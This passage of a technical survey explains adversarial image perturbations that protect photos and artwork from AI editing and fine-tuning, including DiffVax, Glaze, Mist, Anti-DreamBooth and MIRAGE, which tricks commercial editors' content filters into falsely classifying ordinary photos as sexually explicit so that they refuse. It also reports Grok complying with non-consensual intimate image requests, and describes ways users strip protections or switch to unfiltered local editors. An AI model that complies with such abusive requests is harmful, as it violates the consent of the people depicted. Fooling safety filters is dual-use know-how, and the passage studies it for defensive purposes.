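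*DiffVax* (Ozden, Kara et al., 2026) does the optimisation once, in advance, by training a network, the immuniser, that takes a photo and outputs a perturbation for it. In each training round, the immuniser perturbs a photo of a person and Stable Diffusion generates a new background for it. The loss adds the average change to the pixels that show the person to the average brightness of the generated background, which is lowest when the editor fills it with black. The gradient passes back through the editor and adjusts the immuniser's weights. There is no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so the balance between visibility and strength is set during training. The perturbation becomes visible if the first term is removed from the loss, and edits succeed almost unhindered if the second is removed.

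The researchers trained on 800 pictures and tested on 75 others. In the table, lower values in the last two columns mean stronger protection.

| Protection | Time per picture | Graphics memory | Similarity to the unprotected edit (SSIM) | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | not given | not given | 0.585 | 31.62 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 207 s | 10.0 GB | 0.565 | 30.88 |
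| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 911.6 s | 15.8 GB | 0.523 | 29.27 |
| DiffusionGuard | 131.1 s | 7.1 GB | 0.556 | 27.10 |
| DiffVax | 0.07 s | 5.9 GB | 0.526 | 24.17 |

The abstract reports a 250,000-fold speed-up, but these timings imply about 13,000-fold over the slowest method and 1,900-fold over DiffusionGuard, excluding training. Either speed-up would be enough to protect photos during upload. On SSIM, DiffVax scores about the same as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, and all the methods score close to random noise. DiffVax has a clearer advantage in the last column. When 67 participants ranked the edits by how unrealistic they looked, DiffVax came first with an average rank of 1.64, followed by the diffusion attack at 2.63.

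Lee and colleagues compute one pattern for all pictures. Protecting a photo then only requires adding the pattern to its pixel values, which takes almost no time and needs no graphics card.

A single pattern cannot be tailored to each photo, so it has to overwrite the photo's content with something else. Lee and colleagues choose a target concept, such as a tiger. They optimise the pattern on 10,000 pictures so that, under the prompt "tiger", the cross-attention outputs for any perturbed picture resemble those for a tiger picture generated by Stable Diffusion. A second loss term pushes the outputs away from those for the picture's own content. When someone edits a protected photo of a dog, the model bases the edit on the target concept instead of the dog.

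The pattern was compared with methods that optimise each picture separately, including Semantic Attack, a 2024 method that disrupts the cross-attention between picture and prompt.

| Protection | Budget | Time per picture | Graphics memory | Similarity to the unprotected edit (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 16/255 | 8.0 s | 6.5 GB | 0.386 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 16/255 | 212.5 s | 30.8 GB | 0.382 |
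| Semantic Attack | 16/255 | 55.7 s | 9.1 GB | 0.431 |
| One pattern for all pictures | 10/255 | about 0 s | none | 0.332 |

On pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, the single pattern disrupted edits more than the individual ones did, despite its smaller budget. On real photos, the single pattern again had the lowest SSIM, although PhotoGuard's encoder attack removed slightly more of the original content according to a CLIP-based comparison.

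The encoder attack took 207 seconds in one study and 8 in the other, which shows how much hardware and settings matter. Timings are therefore comparable only within the same table.

A shared pattern also has a weakness that individual perturbations lack. Someone who has both the original and protected versions of a single photo can subtract one from the other to get the pattern, except at pixels that were already almost black or white. They can then subtract the pattern from every other photo that carries it. Lee and colleagues reply that their method can generate many different patterns, even for the same target concept. This helps only if protectors use different patterns, and an app that ships with one fixed pattern would give it to everyone who installs the app.

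### Transfer to other open models

The user of an open-weight editor can choose among many models, so the protector may have computed the perturbation on the wrong one. Studies disagree on how well perturbations transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion. Choi and colleagues computed DiffusionGuard on a first-generation inpainting model and found that it still spoiled edits by the second-generation successor, which Stability AI had trained from scratch, while PhotoGuard did not. Ozden and colleagues ran a similar test from version 1.5 to version 2 and report that DiffusionGuard failed completely and that only DiffVax had an effect. Zhao and colleagues tested six protections between the same two versions and found that they lost almost no effectiveness. The three studies used different edits and measures of success, so a protector shouldn't rely on any single figure, even within one model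 family.

Lee and colleagues' single pattern also remained effective on version 2.0. It performed about as well as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack on InstructPix2Pix, an editor derived from Stable Diffusion that follows written instructions.

*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve transfer directly with TDAE, a method that can be added to existing protections. Its first component looks for *flat* optima, which are perturbations that still work when the picture changes slightly. Suppose one perturbation causes damage of 100 on the surrogate model but only 20 after a slight change to any pixel, while another causes 80 and still 70 after such a change. Ordinary optimisation would select the first. But a different editor responds slightly differently to the same picture, so switching editors has a similar effect to changing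 the picture slightly. The second perturbation is therefore more likely to transfer.

In every round, TDAE calculates the gradient at the current perturbation, moves a short trial distance along it, and calculates the gradient there. If the damage changes sharply over that distance, the update moves the perturbation away from that point. This takes two gradient calculations per round, which is less computation than earlier methods that average over many random neighbours.

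The second component prevents the perturbation from depending on one prompt. At regular intervals, the program keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the numerical form of the prompt until the edit works as well as possible again. It then resumes optimising the perturbation against this harder prompt, so the perturbation has to disrupt more of the features that an editor might use.

In one example, the researchers computed Semantic Attack on Stable Diffusion 3 for the instruction "Add a lion", but InstructPix2Pix could still make the edit. When they added TDAE, the edit failed on both models.

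### Whether the perturbation disrupts editing at all

Most of these studies count a protection as successful if the edit of the protected photo differs from the edit of the original. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues asked instead whether the user still gets the edit they requested (*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, June 2025).

One study applied PhotoGuard to Flickr8k, a collection of over 8,000 everyday photos with captions. A language model rewrote each caption in two ways. For a photo of a young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the "close" prompt described a young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the "far" prompt described two cats on a couch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then edited the original and protected versions of each photo with both prompts and five fixed random seeds. These edits regenerated the whole picture, without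 a mask.

Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each result matched its prompt. The researchers calculated

percentage change = (score with protection − score without) / score without.

A working protection should make this negative, but on average it was positive in every setting. With close prompts, 54% of the protected photos gave an edit that matched the prompt at least as well as before according to CLIP-S, and 62% according to PAC-S++. With far prompts, the figures were 62% and 68%.

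The pattern was stronger when the instruction was to change a photo's style, for instance to Cubism. PhotoGuard then left the match unchanged or improved it for 78% of pictures as measured by CLIP-S and 68% as measured by PAC-S++. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, the figures were 54% to 57%.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to how diffusion models treat noise. The denoiser replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt and leaves clean areas mostly unchanged. A protected photo has a noisier latent representation at every step, so the model can change more of it to match the prompt. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels, and again found an increase in every setting.

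The result is a serious objection if "protection" means stopping the editor from following the prompt, but it does not show that PhotoGuard has no effect. The scores compare the edit only with the prompt. If the girl's face disappears and the editor draws an unrelated boy outside a brick house, the edit matches the prompt very well without misusing her likeness. Salman and colleagues expected the editor to keep following the prompt under the encoder attack, so the finding is less surprising for that attack. Tang and colleagues do not state which of the two attacks they ran. For the diffusion attack, Salman and colleagues had measured a weaker match with the prompt, and Ozden and colleagues later found the same in comparison with random noise. Those two studies relied mainly on inpainting, where the user keeps part of the photo.

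Whether a perturbation helps depends on the harm the protector fears. Someone who fears that a stranger will put her face into a compromising scene gains something if the edit no longer preserves her face, even if the scene appears as requested. A photographer who wants to stop others turning a landscape into a passable painting may gain nothing, and the perturbation could even improve the result. Before relying on a tool, a protector should check both whether the output still shows the original content and whether it fulfils the request.

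### Video, talking heads and voices

Protecting a video takes much longer than protecting a single image, because a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. At the speeds that Ozden and colleagues measured, PhotoGuard's encoder attack would take almost 14 hours to protect the clip, and DiffVax about 17 seconds. They applied DiffVax to videos of people that were not used in its training, and describe the results as promising but only a first step.

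People can also use a still photo to make a video. In pose-driven animation, a model takes a person's appearance from one photo and makes them perform movements from another source, such as a dance or a fight. DORMANT protects photos against this use by adding a perturbation that makes the model extract the wrong appearance and makes successive frames inconsistent with one another. In black-box tests, it also degraded videos from six commercial animation services. This is stronger evidence of transfer than exists for most protections against photo editing. The result applies to the services as they were at the time, though, and a distorted video may still be recognisable enough to embarrass someone.

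Talking-head generators animate a portrait so that the person appears to speak a given recording. A protector can try to spoil either the face or the match between the sound and the mouth movements. Voice cloning systems condense a short recording into a numerical description of the speaker's voice, then read out any text in that voice. A protector can similarly perturb the recording so that the description fits a different speaker, with a budget that limits audible noise instead of changes in brightness. A convincing fake speech needs both a face and a voice, but a forger can take them from different sources, so protecting the portrait doesn't prevent the forger from cloning the voice from an old interview.

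## Making a commercial image editor refuse

OpenAI, Google and xAI do not publish the weights of their image editors, so a protector has only black-box access to them. These companies also run content filters that block pictures and requests that break their rules. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues use these filters to protect photos. They perturb an ordinary photo so that the filter wrongly classifies it as sexually explicit and the service refuses to edit it, which they call *false moderation*. Because the filter rejects the picture itself, the refusal should not depend on the requested edit.

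People already misuse these services. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,000 public conversations on X in which Grok generated an image. In about 3% of them, a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of someone who had not consented, and Grok complied.

Without access to the system's internals, a protector can also fool a filter more easily than an editor. Filters all have to recognise much the same forbidden content, while editors differ in design between companies. To fool a filter, the perturbation only has to change one decision rather than spoil a whole generated picture.

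### How MIRAGE computes the perturbation

Nasery and colleagues compared the three companies' usage rules to find content that all of them prohibit. For their main tests, they chose sexually explicit material and collected five pictures and three short texts as examples. These examples are the targets, T.

The protector cannot inspect the real filters either, so the perturbation has to transfer from surrogate models. Most of the surrogates are openly available *encoders*, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that similar pictures get similar lists. CLIP-type encoders do the same for text, so a target can also be a sentence. For each surrogate Fᵢ, the program calculates how closely the perturbed photo resembles the targets on average:

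φᵢ(x + δ) = (1/|T|) · Σ cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)), summed over every target y in T.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a photo's embedding is (1, 0) and a target's is (0, 1), their similarity is 0. A perturbation that turns the photo's embedding to (0.8, 0.6) raises the similarity to 0.6. MIRAGE looks for the perturbation that solves

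maximise Σ φᵢ(x + δ), summed over all surrogates, with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

The main tests used eight surrogates, most of them CLIP-type encoders trained on different data. The others included DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures, and ShieldGemma 2, an open content filter from Google. ShieldGemma 2 rates how unsafe a picture is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program raises that score directly.

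*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single surrogate would probably not be enough. Shi and colleagues perturbed harmless pictures to make open content filters reject them, computing each perturbation on one filter. That filter rejected 76% to 86% of the perturbed pictures, but other filters rejected only 0.7% to 3.7%. They attribute the gap to the filters' different encoders. A perturbation that has to fool eight models at once can rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

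Large photos cause a further difficulty. Many encoders accept only small pictures, typically 224 by 224 pixels. When the program shrinks a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to that size, each pixel the encoder receives stands for about 21 pixels of the original, and the gradient is too coarse to shape the fine pattern. MIRAGE therefore shows each surrogate both the shrunken photo and patches cut from it at full resolution. The score for one surrogate becomes

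φᵢ(whole photo) + (λ/k) · Σ φᵢ(patch), summed over the k patches that most resemble the targets.

At each step, the program cuts out 16 random patches and uses the best eight. With λ = 0.25, the average of these eight counts a quarter as much as the whole photo.

Before each calculation, the program also applies one random change to the picture, such as a crop, a blur, a flip or JPEG compression. A pattern that works only on the exact file scores badly under these changes, so the optimisation favours patterns that still work after them.

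The search runs for 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent. To save memory, the program skips each surrogate with a probability of 30% in each step, but always keeps at least three. For a skipped surrogate, it estimates the gradient by extrapolating from the last two gradients it calculated for that model. Protecting one photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 15 minutes on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card.

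### The test on three services

Nasery and colleagues tested 148 pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Of these, 100 came from a benchmark of varied edits, each with its own instruction. The other 48 were photos of people, and the instruction was always to put the person inside an office. The researchers sent the pictures to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine through developer APIs, and repeated all the experiments on 10 June 2026 for the final figures.

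For comparison, they ran earlier protections with the open editor FLUX.2 Klein as the surrogate. These methods aim to spoil the edit rather than cause a refusal, so they used a Gemini model to judge whether each edit had failed. They also tried Square Attack, which needs no gradients but queries a system repeatedly. They ran it against OpenAI's public moderation tool, which is separate from the filter inside GPT-Image-2.

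| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Square Attack (refusals) | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE (refusals) | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The low figures for Square Attack suggest that the services would rarely have refused to edit these pictures without MIRAGE. Noise alone doesn't explain the refusals, because the earlier protections in this test had the same perturbation budget as MIRAGE and the services still made most of the edits. Noise can have this effect in other models. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports that minor image perturbations can trigger needless refusals in models that answer questions about images.

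All three services refused all 48 photos of people, so every failure was among the 100 varied pictures. Gemini refused about 83% of those and Grok about 91%. Protection is therefore likely to be somewhat better than the overall figures for portraits and somewhat worse for other subjects.

The method needs a fairly large perturbation budget. At 8/255, the services refused between 75.0% and 89.6% of the photos of people. At 4/255, GPT-Image-2 refused half of them, Grok 22.9% and Gemini 16.7%, and at 2/255 no service refused more than 7.1%. The higher budgets leave visible artefacts in some pictures.

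The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the refusal rates for the photos of people at 8/255, where the differences are clearest.

| Version of MIRAGE | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.6% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Six surrogates instead of eight | 89.6% | 62.5% | 77.1% |
| Four surrogates | 77.1% | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Whole photo only, without patches | 66.7% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
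| Graphic violence as the target | 33.3% | 2.1% | 62.1% |
| Without selection by OpenAI's moderation tool | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |

Adding the patches raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%. Without the patches, Grok refused only 31.2% of the photos even at 16/255. Increasing the number of surrogates from four to six helped more than increasing it from six to eight, and the number of surrogates mattered much less at 16/255.

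The last row concerns an optional check in which the program submits the current version to OpenAI's public moderation tool every 250 steps and, at the end, keeps the version with the highest score. Omitting this check worked slightly better on Gemini and Grok, which suggests that it favours patterns specific to OpenAI's tool.

The choice of target had a very large effect on Gemini. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. They tested older editors from Google and OpenAI on harmless and unsafe pictures from 11 categories, using both harmless and harmful instructions. In the sexual category, OpenAI's editor made 60.4% of the requested edits to harmless pictures but only 14.8% of those to unsafe ones. In the hate category, the figures were 65.9% and 68.1%, so the picture's content made almost no difference. They suggest that companies have had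 many years to develop nudity detectors, whereas hateful content depends more on context.

Across all categories, the two editors refused only 22% to 24% of harmless instructions applied to unsafe pictures, so a perturbation that makes a photo look unsafe without imitating a particular category would often fail. MIRAGE works because it imitates the kind of picture that the editors' filters block most consistently.

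### Users who process the photo first

Nasery and colleagues then tested what happens when someone alters a protected photo before uploading it. The table shows only refusals, for the 48 photos of people at 16/255.

| What the user does first | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurs it, halves its size, compresses it or takes a screenshot | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Crops it to the person | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
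| Evens out the distribution of brightness | 93.8% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Photographs it on a screen (simulated) | 91.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Converts it to greyscale | 89.6% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Crops it to a square, adjusts the contrast and sharpens it | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Has an open image model remove the noise | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Optimises it against public encoders | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

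The protection holds up well against classical image processing. Neither JPEG compression at quality 50 nor halving the image size had any effect. The lowest rate was 73% (72% in the paper's text), for the square crop that social networks use in previews. The researchers also cut out the person precisely and pasted them onto a white background. The figures for this test are identical to those for greyscale on all three services, so one set may be a copying error.

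In the denoising test, a user asks FLUX.2 Klein to clean the photo and sends the result to the commercial editor. GPT-Image-2 refused to edit 56.2% of the cleaned photos. For another 14.6%, it returned an edit that the automatic judge found no longer showed the same person. If those edits count as unusable, the protection still worked for 70.8% of the photos. On Gemini and Grok, counting unusable edits did not change the rates.

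The most effective countermeasure runs MIRAGE's objective in reverse. The user uses four public encoders to compute a second perturbation that makes the photo resemble the forbidden targets as little as possible. This took 2,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the protection. The services then refused at most 10.5% of the photos. If edits that showed a different person also count as successes, the protection worked for 47.9% of photos on GPT-Image-2, 14.6% on Gemini and 12.5% on Grok. The paper's text gives 12.5% as the refusal rate for both Gemini and Grok, but its detailed results show lower rates.

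All these experiments assume that the user changes only the photo and does not try to reword the instruction to avoid a refusal. Yang and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction influenced the older editors' decisions far more than the picture did, so this assumption needs to be tested separately.

A user can also avoid the filter by running an open editor on their own computer. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor. The hosted service blocked 61.9% of the requests that involved unsafe sexual images. The open model behind it, which they ran locally, refused none of the 5,940 requests in the whole test. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) raises this as an objection to MIRAGE, which depends on safeguards that an unrestricted editor lacks.

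Nasery and colleagues suggest combining false moderation with a PhotoGuard-style objective for a known open editor. In a few example pictures, the commercial services refused to edit the photo and FLUX.2 Klein produced degraded edits. The paper gives no success rates for this combination.

VETO may be a stronger candidate for the open-editor part. It spreads the editor's attention across the whole photo, so that the editor cannot pick out the details it needs. On the open editor FLUX.2, a perturbation budget of only 4/255 cut the success rate of edits that move a subject into a new scene from 83.3% to 6.0%. But a combined perturbation would have to fit both objectives into one budget, and MIRAGE alone already uses most of the distortion that people are likely to accept.

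### How the mix of users changes the result

Overall protection depends on who tries to edit the photo. The calculation below uses four rates close to those in the tests and two invented mixes of users. "Blocked" includes unusable edits.

| User | Attempts blocked | Mostly casual users | Many determined users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads the photo unaltered | 88% | 80% | 20% |
| Crops it or changes its colours first | 79% | 15% | 20% |
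| Optimises it against public encoders | 12.5% | 3% | 20% |
| Uses a local editor without a filter | 0% | 2% | 40% |

The blocked share is about 83% with mostly casual users (0.80 × 88 + 0.15 × 79 + 0.03 × 12.5 + 0.02 × 0) and about 36% with many determined users (0.20 × 88 + 0.20 × 79 + 0.20 × 12.5 + 0.40 × 0).

The two cases need different improvements. If a better version of MIRAGE blocked every unaltered upload, the overall rate would rise by almost 10 percentage points in the first case but only 2.4 in the second, where local editors are the main problem.

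The calculation is per attempt, and one person can make several. Someone refused by Gemini can try Grok, and needs only one service to make the edit. They may also look for a local editor, which would move them to the last row. The first mix is a reasonable guess for a photo that many strangers might edit on impulse. A person with a persistent stalker should plan for the last two rows.

### Whether the filters will stay as they are

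A provider can change its filter at any time without announcing it. Nasery and colleagues noticed this when Grok's refusal rate fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026. They still argue that the protector has a lasting advantage, because companies set their filters to refuse in doubtful cases. A harmful output can lead to lawsuits and damage a company's reputation, whereas refusing a harmless edit does the company little harm.

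Other measurements only partly support this. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Google's editor refused about 11% of harmless edits to harmless pictures on sensitive themes, and OpenAI's refused about 7%. On everyday photos, the refusal rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. The companies evidently accept some false alarms but keep them rare for ordinary customers.

Providers also differ in how often they refuse. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested image generation with prompts on topics such as race, religion and professions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Yet GPT Image 2 was the service that refused every photo protected with MIRAGE. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's requests included no input photo, but it suggests that MIRAGE can work on a service that rarely refuses other requests. The provider's tolerance matters more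 afterwards, because it affects whether the company corrects the error.

Providers also have a reason to correct these false refusals that is unrelated to protected portraits. Shi and colleagues treat the same technique as a form of sabotage, in which a competitor could spread perturbed pictures of landscapes or pets so that customers who used them would have their requests refused. The researchers call for filters that resist false alarms as well as missed violations. Such a filter would probably also accept a photo protected with MIRAGE, since the provider cannot easily tell protection from sabotage.

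OpenAI has since released a successor to the service that Nasery and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the new version builds on the same safety system. A model that reasons about policy checks the input pictures, the prompt and the finished output. OpenAI also reports that it now evaluates its safeguards more by the risk of real harmful output and less by whether content matches a list of categories. A filter tuned this way could be more likely to allow a harmless office scene. But the new service still blocks pictures at the input stage, and a reasoning model can be misled if its encoder misreads the photo. MIRAGE's 100% for GPT-Image-2, measured in June 2026, may therefore not hold for the newer service.

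A company's products can differ in what they refuse, even at the same time. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the GPT-Image-2 developer interface, even with moderation set to "low", refused requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. Nasery and colleagues tested only developer interfaces, but many abusers use an app. No independent group appears to have repeated their tests on either kind of product by early December 2026.

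### Costs for the owner and for other people

The editor refuses to edit the protected file no matter who uploads it. The owner can keep the original and edit that instead, but a relative who wants to brighten a family photo, or a newspaper with permission to crop a portrait using an AI tool, has only the protected version.

The perturbation might also trigger filters unrelated to editing. Social networks check uploads for nudity, and MIRAGE is designed to transfer to filters the protector has never seen. A site could therefore block or remove the protected photo when the owner posts it. The tests did not cover this, so it would be safer to test the method first on the site where the photo will appear.

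Refusals could also lead to account suspensions, which is a more serious concern. The error message in the developer's forum post includes the category "sexual", so a service can record an alleged sexual violation along with the refusal. OpenAI reports that it reviews conversations for biological misuse and suspends some accounts when it detects an ongoing pattern. It also describes broader monitoring and enforcement for images, but does not say whether repeated refusals of this kind would count towards enforcement. A suspension might deter an abuser, but it could also affect someone who downloaded a protected picture in good faith.

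The risk is greatest with photos of children. A filter that recognises a child and also classifies the picture as sexually explicit could trigger an alert far more serious than an ordinary refusal, and a parent might come under suspicion. Until someone has tested how services respond, false moderation is a poor choice for such photos.

Nasery and colleagues suggest that a protector can check a finished photo before posting it by sending it to a commercial editor and confirming that the editor refuses to edit it. Repeating this check is the most direct way to find out whether the protection still works after a filter has changed. However, each check requires the protector to submit an apparently explicit picture from her own account.

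## Making fine-tuning on protected images fail

To make fine-tuning fail, the protector has to disrupt a training run that has not happened yet, whereas protection against editing targets a model that already exists. The protector does not know which model the unauthorised user will start from, how long they will train it or which other pictures they will add.

Users commonly copy a person or a style from a few pictures in one of three ways. *Textual inversion* leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns only a numerical representation of a new word, which then stands for the person or style in prompts. *DreamBooth* changes the weights so that a rare word such as "sks" comes to mean the person. Four photos and about 1,000 training steps are enough. *LoRA* keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes less memory.

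### The two-level objective

Researchers write the protector's problem as one optimisation inside another:

maximise G(θ*) over all δᵢ between −ε and ε,

where θ* is the set of weights θ that minimises Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ).

Here xᵢ are the protector's pictures, δᵢ their perturbations and L the training loss. G measures how badly the trained model reproduces the person or style in the clean pictures. The inner level represents the unauthorised user, who trains the best model they can on the protected pictures. The outer level maximises G for that trained model by changing the perturbations.

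Suppose a model learns only the average brightness of its training pictures. Two clean pictures have brightness 100 and 110, so the model learns 105. With a budget of 8, the protector can brighten both pictures by 8, and the model learns 113. If she brightens one by 8 and darkens the other by 8, the model still learns 105. If she brightens only one, the model learns 109. Perturbations on different pictures therefore need to push the model in the same direction, and clean pictures dilute their effect.

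A real model's weights depend on its training pictures in a far more complicated way. To calculate the exact gradient, a program would have to store all 1,000 or so training steps and trace the result back through them. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) note in *MetaCloak* that most computers lack the memory for this. Practical methods replace the inner level with something less demanding to compute, and they differ mainly in what they use instead.

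### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, worked with image classifiers and chose perturbations that make training pictures as easy as possible. A network learns from its errors. If a perturbation already gives away the correct label, the error is close to zero and the picture barely changes the weights. The network comes to rely on the perturbation and fails on clean pictures, which lack it. Both levels of the optimisation therefore minimise the same loss:

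minimise over θ the average of [ minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the classifier with weights θ and y is the correct label. The program trains a surrogate classifier for a few steps, then uses projected gradient descent to adjust the perturbations so that its loss falls further. It alternates between the two until the classifier makes almost no errors on the protected pictures.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier labelled 94.8% of new pictures correctly after training on clean pictures, but 19.9% after training on unlearnable examples. Guessing would give 10%. The same perturbations reduced the accuracy of three other types of classifier to between 19% and 29%. Perturbations that made each picture harder to classify, instead of easier, did not stop the classifier from learning.

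The effect depended on protecting almost all the pictures. When 20% of them were clean, accuracy rose to 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a classifier trained on those clean pictures alone. The protected pictures added little, but the clean ones were enough to train a fairly accurate classifier.

Huang and colleagues tested this on faces by protecting all the training photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection. The recogniser then identified these 50 in only 16% of clean test photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a face verifier, which compares two photos instead of choosing from a list of known people, still worked well for the 50, because it had learned to describe faces in general from the photos of the other 10,525. Someone who wants to stay out of a face search engine therefore gains less protection than the 16% suggests.

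These results from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, *adversarial training*, in which the user adds further perturbations during training so that the network learns to ignore them, restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79%.

### Perturbing against a fixed model

An image generator does not learn class labels that a perturbation could give away. Most protections against fine-tuning a generator take the opposite approach to unlearnable examples and make the training loss as large as possible. AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced to protect paintings, omits the inner level altogether. It uses the finished model as if training would not change it, and solves

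maximise the average of ‖D(z, t) − η‖², with the usual limit on δ,

where z is the protected picture's latent representation after the program has added noise η of strength t, and D is the denoiser's prediction of that noise. The program draws a new noise pattern and strength at random in each step.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) draws on earlier work to explain why a perturbation that causes errors in the current model also spoils the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning teaches the model to correct those errors, and the model then applies the same correction to every new picture it generates, including those that don't need it.

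Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly with textual inversion, which does leave the weights fixed, and scored the results automatically. In Liang and Wu (2023), *Mist*, two of the same researchers extended the method to DreamBooth. Mist adds an encoder attack to AdvDM's objective:

maximise w · (the denoiser's average error) − ‖E(t) − E(x + δ)‖,

where E is the encoder, t is now a target picture filled with repetitions of the word "MIST", and w sets the balance between the two terms. Liang and Wu protected paintings by Van Gogh with a budget of 17/255 and generated 50 pictures from each trained model. The table gives their precision score, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. Lower values mean stronger protection. "Cropped" means that the user cut 64 pixels from each side of the protected paintings and enlarged them again before training.

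| Perturbation | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Denoiser attack only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Encoder attack only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both (Mist's default) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The denoiser attack works best when the denoiser is not retrained. Against DreamBooth, which retrains it, the attack is weaker, and it fails completely if the images are cropped. The encoder attack is more effective against DreamBooth, which usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so the model still trains on wrong representations of the protected images. Mist's default, a compromise between the two attacks, gave only modest protection against DreamBooth after cropping. The evaluation covered one painter, used an early version of Stable Diffusion, and had no human judges for these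 scores. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Mist's perturbations are more visible than Glaze's.

### Glaze: moving a picture towards another style

Glaze also relies on the encoder but aims at a narrower failure. The model may learn what an artist draws, as long as it learns the wrong style. An encoder attack towards an arbitrary target wastes much of the budget on changing the subject and composition. Glaze therefore needs a target that differs from the original only in style, and it produces one in three steps:

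1. The program selects a target style from a list of well-known artists and genres. It measures how far each candidate is from the artist's own work in the encoder's representation and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance.
2. An image generator repaints each of the artist's pictures in the target style, for example as a Van Gogh, while keeping the subject and layout.
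3. The program perturbs the original picture so that the encoder's output resembles its output for the repainted one.

The last step solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0),

where x_T is the repainted picture. LPIPS is a score for how different two pictures look to people, and p, the budget, was 0.05 in most tests. The second term is zero within the budget and grows once the perturbation exceeds it. A picture took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. The protection works best if an artist uses the same target for all her pictures, for the reason that the brightness example illustrates.

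Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on 26 to 34 unpublished pieces from each of four living artists and on work by 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an older kind of generator, DALL·E-mega, on the pictures. Professional artists then compared originals with imitations for 13 of the artists and rated how well the protection had worked. For the living artists and Stable Diffusion, they rated the protection successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for imitations made from unprotected work. On Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose training method the researchers did not know, the figure was 92.5%.

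In these ratings, a clumsy imitation counts as a success for Glaze even if some of the artist's style is recognisable. This is reasonable for an illustrator whose clients expect polished work, but it is a lower bar than making the style disappear. It may also explain why 87.2% of ratings were favourable when only a quarter of the training pictures carried a perturbation. These figures apply only to generators from 2022 and the countermeasures that Glaze's makers tried. A later study by Hönig and colleagues found much weaker protection.

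### Training a surrogate along the way

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, put the inner level back in a shortened form. The protector needs two small sets of photos of the same person, one to protect and one to keep private as a clean reference. Their main algorithm starts with an ordinary Stable Diffusion model as the surrogate and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the surrogate.
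2. Fine-tune the copy briefly on the clean reference photos.
3. Adjust the perturbations so that the copy's denoising error on the protected photos rises.
4. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.

The surrogate therefore undergoes training similar to the unauthorised user's, and the perturbations are updated as the surrogate changes. A simpler version trains one model on clean photos in advance and uses it to compute all the perturbations.

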